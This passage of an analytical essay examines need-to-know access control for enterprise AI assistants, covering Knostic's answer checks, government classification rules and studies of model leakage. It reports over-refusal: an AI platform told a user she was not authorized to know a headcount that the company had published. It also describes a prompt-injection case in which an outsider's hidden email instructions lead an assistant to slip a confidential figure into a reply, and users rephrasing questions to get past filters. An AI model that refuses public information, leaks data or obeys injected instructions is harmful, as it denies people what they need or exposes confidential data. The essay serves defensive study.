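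The case is harder if the engineer asks whether her own job is at risk. Her work does not require the answer, so a need-to-know rule would withhold it. Few people have a stronger interest in the matter, but the rule depends only on what the organization needs her to know. Under Nissenbaum's theory, her interest would count because the information is about her. It might still be better to wait to tell her, because a draft list can change and most people would rather hear such news from a manager. Neither test would allow the assistant to tell her that her job is safe when it is not.

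Even a refusal can reveal information about a secret. Suppose the assistant always declines to discuss layoffs when a plan exists, and declines one time in ten when there is none. A refusal is then ten times as likely if a plan exists, so by Bayes' rule it raises the engineer's estimate of the chance of layoffs from 5% to 34%.

US agencies can address this problem by refusing to confirm or deny that records exist, which the executive order allows when "their existence or nonexistence is itself classified". The reply protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when there are no records. A company that copied the practice would have to refuse every question about staffing, including whether a team is hiring. It could avoid these refusals by replying that it has announced no changes in her department, which is true whether or not any are planned.

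Need-to-know works worst for people who read out of curiosity. An engineer might read customer complaints from a region she has nothing to do with and find the cause of a fault that nobody had been able to trace. She could not have shown a need beforehand, because she learned why the complaints mattered only by reading them. The executive order lets an agency waive need-to-know for one group that reads this way, historical researchers, if the agency determines in writing that their access is consistent with national security. A company that values discoveries like the engineer's would have to leave most of its material outside the rule.

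### Who decides, and for how long

A government employee who doubts that a colleague needs certain information can ask the colleague, a supervisor or a security officer. When an AI assistant answers, no employee is there to make that check, so the company must make most of the decisions beforehand. The author of a document knows what is sensitive in it but may not know who else needs it. A department head knows the staff's tasks but has reasons to guard the department's information. Milovanovic recommends workshops with business managers to define what each kind of user does, which at least involves people who know the work.

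Decisions about who needs to know something will go out of date. The Marine Corps guidance warns that a friend who has left a secret program no longer has a "need" to keep up with it. The executive order requires agencies to update their distribution lists at least once a year, and recipients to report relevant changes in status. A yearly update would be far too slow for the intern, whose part in the acquisition might last three weeks. If the company records only her job title, the assistant will refuse her when the work begins. If someone adds her to a list and forgets to remove her, the assistant will keep answering her after the work ends. The same neglect leaves old file permissions in place, but it is harder to avoid with need-to-know because tasks change more often than jobs.

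The rule needs an exception for urgent cases. In an emergency, the order lets an agency head or a designee disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible, but the official must keep the disclosure small and report it promptly. A company could similarly let a manager override an assistant's refusal and record the reason.

### The cost of undersharing

Yu accepts that undersharing, or withholding too much, is also a failure. According to the notes to his episode of Security You Should Know, he discusses how to find places where people could share more. Knostic promises on Microsoft's marketplace to prevent both oversharing and undersharing.

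In *Nobody buys shared*, O'Dea (2026), an internal communications consultant, describes asking an AI platform at a human resources technology conference in Paris how many people worked for the company. The platform searched several systems for two minutes and 36 seconds, then told her she was not authorized to know, although the number was in the company's annual report. O'Dea blames the way companies store headcount, in HR systems "behind permissions designed for personal records".

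She does not name the platform, and nothing suggests that it used Knostic's controls. Her diagnosis supports Yu's complaint that permissions on stored records are too imprecise for the questions people ask. But few employees need the exact headcount to do their jobs, so a strict need-to-know rule could also have led the assistant to refuse. The better reason to answer was that disclosing the headcount would harm no one.

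Whether the assistant should share a fact depends on how likely the user is to need it and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the user needs the fact, *B* the harm of withholding it from someone who needs it, and *H* the harm of giving it to someone who does not. If telling a person who needs the fact does no harm, the assistant should answer when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). For a layoff list where wrongful disclosure does 20 times as much harm as wrongful refusal, the assistant should be more than 95% sure that the user needs it. For a published headcount, *H* is zero, so any chance that the user needs the number is enough.

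On this reasoning, a company should apply need-to-know only to facts that could do damage, and let people ask freely about everything else. This fits Yu's praise of open companies in KuppingerCole's transcript of his 2023 talk. It also fits the slogan in the notes to *How To Make Your AI Less Chatty*, Hardy and Young's interview with him: security teams should stop being the "department of no" and become the "department of know".

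It fits less well with the question Milovanovic gives as Knostic's starting point: "What does this person, in this role, truly need to know?" If every answer has to pass that test, employees will learn little outside their roles, and the open company Yu admired will be hard to sustain. The people who decide what counts as sensitive will often be executives, and Yu expected some of them to resist openness. The US government at least has a check on excessive secrecy. The executive order allows sanctions against officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently classify information in violation of its rules, and requires agencies to provide a secure way to report over-classification. A company that adopts need-to-know would need some equivalent so that employees can challenge refusals.

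## How need-to-know could be enforced, and whether it works

Knostic's remedy has six steps, which the company describes across several product pages and articles. Knostic works out what each role needs to know, asks the assistant test questions as users in different roles, compares the answers with the policy, and corrects the permissions and labels that led to any bad answers. Then, while employees use the assistant, software checks each answer before the user sees it and flags users who repeatedly ask questions related to a forbidden subject.

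### Knostic's method, step by step

Knostic combines interviews with software to work out what each role needs. Besides the workshops that Milovanovic recommends, it promises to sort a company's content automatically by "usage patterns, relationships, and context". Usage is a reasonable first guess, but it records only what people have already opened, so it gives no information about the needs of an intern who joined an acquisition team yesterday and has opened nothing yet.

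Milovanovic calls the test questions "knowledge pings". One tests whether an HR coordinator can access the product roadmap, and another whether a marketing intern can learn next quarter's earnings targets. In the layoff case, the software would submit a question about upcoming changes as an engineer and check the answer. Microsoft already recommends test searches in different roles, so the method is new mostly in its scale. A hypothetical company with 40 roles and 50 sensitive subjects would need 10,000 questions to test each role on each subject with five wordings, and would have to repeat them as its files changed. Using one standard test account per role would also miss anything a particular engineer can still open from an old job.

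Knostic's *knowledge oversharing detection* page says that when an answer breaks the policy, the software will trace it to the Teams channel, OneDrive folder or SharePoint library it came from. The suggested fixes are a policy block, a new sensitivity label or a task for someone to review access. Knostic's *Copilot is oversharing your enterprise data* page gives a plainer instruction: "Adjust permissions for files and URLs."

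This fourth step is the ordinary permission work that Yu calls insufficient. Knostic can reply that its questions show which of a company's thousands of careless permissions matter most, which is useful. But up to this point, the customer has only bought a better way to prioritize permission fixes. The step also doesn't stop an assistant from inferring sensitive information from harmless documents, because tracing the answer to its sources would lead only to documents that should stay open.

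The new control is the fifth step. Knostic's software checks an answer against permissions, Microsoft's labels and the customer's own rules, then blocks or rewrites it, so that "Finance sees numbers, interns see abstracts". According to Knostic, answers pass through its system, which then deletes them under a policy the customer sets. A check of permissions and labels would not flag an answer that inferred the layoffs. A rule restricting the subject of planned cuts to HR and the directors might, because it applies whatever documents the answer came from.

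Even a perfect answer check would not stop the engineer from asking about the lease, the vacancies and the calendar separately and drawing the conclusion herself. The sixth step, flagging what Yu calls "dancing around", is meant for users like her. But someone planning a desk move, or hoping to refer a friend for a job, might ask the same questions. The company would also have to record and analyze what its employees ask, which many of them would regard as surveillance. Knostic has published no figure for how often such flags are right.

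### Checking answers with and without permission trimming

Knostic describes two designs without distinguishing between them. In one, the answer check is an extra layer. Milovanovic writes in *Glean Secures LLM Search. Who Stops Oversharing?* that Knostic "doesn't replace your DLP or access control". (DLP, or data loss prevention, is software that looks for sensitive data leaving its proper place.) Glean still limits retrieval to what the user may open, and Knostic then checks the answer.

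Milovanovic describes the other design in an article on discretion, claiming that with smart output controls "AIs can be trusted with full data access". "Full" might mean everything the asking user may open. But Milovanovic also proposes controlling what an assistant shares rather than what it can see. Read literally, that means the model can read all the company's files, and only a check on its answers prevents it from disclosing them to the user.

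A failed check could expose more in the design without permission trimming. With trimming, an answer the check should have blocked tells the engineer something she could have found by opening files herself, so the design can only reduce the exposure a company already has. Without trimming, the same mistake could give her the chief executive's emails or a colleague's medical records, which she couldn't have opened herself. An outsider who tricked the assistant through her account could reach those too.

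There is still a serious argument for letting the model read more. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues point out in *Contextual Candour* (2026) that one paragraph may contain both public revenue growth and a confidential acquisition. Filtering out the paragraph to protect the acquisition also hides the revenue growth. They also note that a model can truthfully tell an intern the company was "profitable" only if it has seen the revenue figures or something derived from them. Yu's Black Hat demonstration depended on such access. If the HR employee had no permission to open the sales data, only an assistant that could read it on her behalf could have told her which departments contributed most.

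A company could write that summary in advance and give HR access to it. Srivastav and colleagues consider it infeasible to split documents more finely at scale. That seems right for millions of files, but probably not for the few dozen subjects whose exposure would do real damage.

### The case for strict rules

Some security researchers reject answer checks as a main defense. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, call output filters and similar defenses "fundamentally probabilistic", meaning they work only some of the time. The researchers want a fixed rule that a system may use a document only if everyone involved in the exchange has permission to open it.

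Their main example is an email assistant. An outsider sends an employee a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant, while drafting a reply, looks up a confidential figure and includes it in disguised form. The employee reads the draft, sees nothing odd and sends it. A filter that searches for sensitive wording would probably miss it too. Under the strict rule, the figure never reaches the model because the outsider has no permission to see it. To share such material, the employee must give explicit consent.

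The rule also covers fine-tuning, where a company trains a model further on its own documents. After that training, the company can't check permissions on each document when someone asks a question. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let a person use a fine-tuned model only if she may open every document it was trained on. Training on more documents thus tends to reduce the number of people who can use the model. One of their methods for balancing the two starts with each distinct access list and finds all the documents open to everyone on it. It then adds anyone else who can open all those documents, and picks the group with the largest product of people and documents. Suppose 50 engineers can all open 200 documents, of which 30 are open to the whole staff of 400. The products are 10,000 for the engineers and 12,000 for the whole staff, so the method would train the model on the 30 shared documents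 and let all 400 people use it.

These researchers work at Microsoft, which offers a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product, so they have a commercial interest, as Yu does. Their position paper doesn't measure leak rates, and they concede that access lists "can be incorrect".

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, try to let people with different permissions share one model. They divide training data into domains, each a set of records with the same access requirements, and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on each domain. When a user asks a question, the system switches on only the adapters for domains that user may access. If the user has access to several domains, the system can merge the adapters for those domains or use one trained on their combined data.

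To test the separation, Jayaraman and colleagues define "access advantage", on a scale from 0 to 1, as the average difference between how well the model's responses reflect domains the user may access and how well they reflect domains the user may not. If accuracy were 80% on permitted material and 30% on forbidden material (invented figures), the advantage would be 0.5. An auditor would still have to find out whether the 30% came from leaks or from general knowledge. The experiments used small Mistral and Llama models, and the published version covers five public datasets. When such a system combines domains, its running time grows in proportion to the number in use, according to *PermDoRA* (2026), a later study that uses the same measures.

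Milovanovic cites the Permissioned LLMs work as support for adding protection on top of Glean. It supports the layered design but fits poorly with the design that only checks answers. Such a check is probabilistic, and Jayaraman and colleagues hold that probabilistic solutions are unsatisfactory for access control.

Strict rules, however, only enforce the access lists a company already has. They don't keep a mistakenly shared layoff plan from the engineer until an administrator corrects the list. They cannot catch the other two kinds of oversharing, because the facilities planner has permission to open the plan he asks about, and an assistant that infers layoffs uses only documents the user is allowed to open.

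### Can models keep confidences?

Whether an answer check can fill that gap depends on how well language models apply rules about who may know what. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tested this with very simple rules. Employees could see their own records, supervisors could see their staff's, and HR could see everyone's. The researchers invented a company of 45,233 people and gave each model the relevant record, five others and the rules.

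The best performer, Grok-2, handled 65% of unauthorized requests correctly, and GPT-4o handled 58%. Llama 3.3 answered 98% of legitimate requests correctly but handled only 24% of unauthorized ones correctly, which suggests that it mostly answered whatever anyone asked. GPT-4o also gave the right answer to only 59% of supervisors' legitimate questions about their staff. These models are now old. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary database permission would have enforced the same rules, and they recommend using a model's own judgment only alongside access controls.

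The October 2026 experiments by Srivastav and colleagues are the closest available test of the design in which the model reads everything. The researchers built a synthetic set of company records with eight levels of sensitivity and four roles, from intern to executive. The model saw a complete record and had to adjust its answer to the role. They tested models including Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They counted an answer as a leak if it disclosed at least one forbidden fact, even in paraphrase or as a rounded number.

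| Setup | Answers that leaked | Answers consistent with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, given the policy as instructions | 47% | 90% |
| Qwen, with a second pass by Qwen to filter the answer | 34% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1, given the policy as instructions | 18% | 96% |
| Qwen, with a second pass by GPT-5.1 | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen, specially trained on the policy | 6% | 96% |

The special training rewarded the model for giving each role a suitable level of detail and penalized it for leaks. When an intern asked about a hiring plan, the trained model said that HR was working on it and suggested asking a mentor. When an executive asked, it gave the $2.3 million budget and mentioned severance for 11 people. This is very close to what Yu describes, and it shows that a model can learn to tailor its answers much better than it does with instructions alone.

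Too many leaks remain for the method to be the only defense. The rates for restricted roles are higher than the averages, which include executives, who may see everything and so cannot receive a leak. On medical records, the trained Qwen model leaked in 10% of answers, but a Llama model with the same training leaked in 38%. The roles were also nested, with each one entitled to everything the role below it could see. That pattern would break if an intern on an acquisition team needed a name that a vice president did not. Changing the policy would also be a problem, because training builds it into the model. Srivastav and colleagues say that their method is not a standalone solution.

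All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best may do better. The figures also come from questions where the model was given the whole record, so they do not predict how often an assistant at a real company, with permission trimming, would overshare.

No independent test of Knostic's own product appears to have been published, and the company's prizes at the RSA and Black Hat conferences are no substitute for one. On its product page, Knostic promises to "slash false positives over time" but gives no error rate. In *Knostic*, a product profile updated in July 2026, Cankurt describes the company's claim to be the first platform for need-to-know controls as "vendor positioning".

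### What an error rate means in practice

Those missing numbers matter, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose employees ask an assistant 10,000 questions a day, and 1% of the answers would reveal information beyond the asker's need to know. A filter catches 95% of those answers and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

| | Answers | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would cross the line | 100 | 95 | 5 |
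| Harmless | 9,900 | 198 | 9,702 |

Each day, the filter lets 5 leaks through and wrongly refuses 198 harmless questions. Those make up about two-thirds of its 293 refusals, even though both error rates sound low, because harmless questions far outnumber the ones it should refuse.

The filter prevents 95 leaks but causes 198 wrong refusals, so it helps only if a leak does more than about twice as much harm as a wrong refusal. It is clearly worth using for a layoff list, since a leak in the earlier example did 20 times as much harm as a refusal. For routine information, it does more harm than good. A company could reduce wrong refusals by checking only questions about sensitive subjects. If it could reliably pick out 1,000 questions that included all 100 dangerous ones, wrong refusals would fall from 198 to 18.

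A catch rate of 95% may also be optimistic. In experiments by Srivastav and colleagues, adding GPT-5.1 as a filter cut Qwen's leaks by about 78%. At that rate, 22 of the 100 would get through each day. A persistent user can also rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that recognizes a subject will probably recognize it again, but the risk from repeated attempts is still a good reason to watch for them despite the false alarms.

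### Agents that act for a user

An employee who asks an assistant a question is the one who learns the answer, but when an AI agent writes an email or report for her, someone else may read it. Suppose the HR manager tells her agent to update the engineer about an office move. The agent is allowed to read the layoff plan because the manager is allowed to read it and needs it for her job. She would pass a need-to-know check, but the agent has to consider what the engineer should know.

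Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *CI-Work* with 125 simulated office tasks, using an approach based on Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. In the standard setup, each task had four items the recipient needed and four the agent should have withheld. Agents disclosed at least one sensitive item in between 16% (DeepSeek-R1) and 51% (Grok-3) of tasks. But DeepSeek-R1 also passed on only 53% of the necessary items. GPT-5 passed on 93% and disclosed something sensitive in 28% of tasks.

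Instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut the violation rate from 28% to 21%, but it conveyed only 81% of what the recipient needed. Telling it to reason about the sender, the recipient and each item resulted in a 22% violation rate and conveyed 85% of the needed information. When the user pressed for thoroughness and listed sources to consult, the violation rate nearly doubled. Within the GPT-4.1 family, larger models did the task better but leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that smaller models sometimes overlook the sensitive details. If so, more capable models will not necessarily leak less.

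Under the rule Bhatt and colleagues propose, the agent must leave the layoff plan out of the HR manager's email or get the manager's consent, because the engineer cannot open the plan. The rule would also keep out a harmless fact, such as the date of the office move, if it happened to be stored only in a restricted file.

Yu's published method is based on what a person in a given role needs to know and could in principle apply to the recipient. Neither he nor Knostic appears to have set out how that would work for agents. An undated SANS notice for a webcast with Yu mentions "intent-aware access policies", but in connection with assistants such as Copilot. Knostic's recent work on agents mostly concerns a different danger, compromised programming tools. An anonymous wiki entry, *Knostic* (2026), describes its second product, Kirin, as a control for coding agents and the extensions and servers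 they connect to. In June 2026 the company published research on a campaign to spread infected extensions, and its *Data Governance in the Age of LLMs* page advertises a webinar summary in which Yu discusses similar supply-chain risks.

A separate proposal, *Beyond Zero* (2026), comes closer to need-to-know for agents. It describes a system that uses AI to build a live map of a company from its HR and project records. The map covers each person's job and seniority and, for an agent, the human who controls it. The system prepares this information in advance so that it can quickly decide whether to grant access to a resource. It bases access on a judgment about people's work, whereas Yu would apply that judgment to the answer. This could help with short assignments such as the intern's, if someone keeps the project records up to date.
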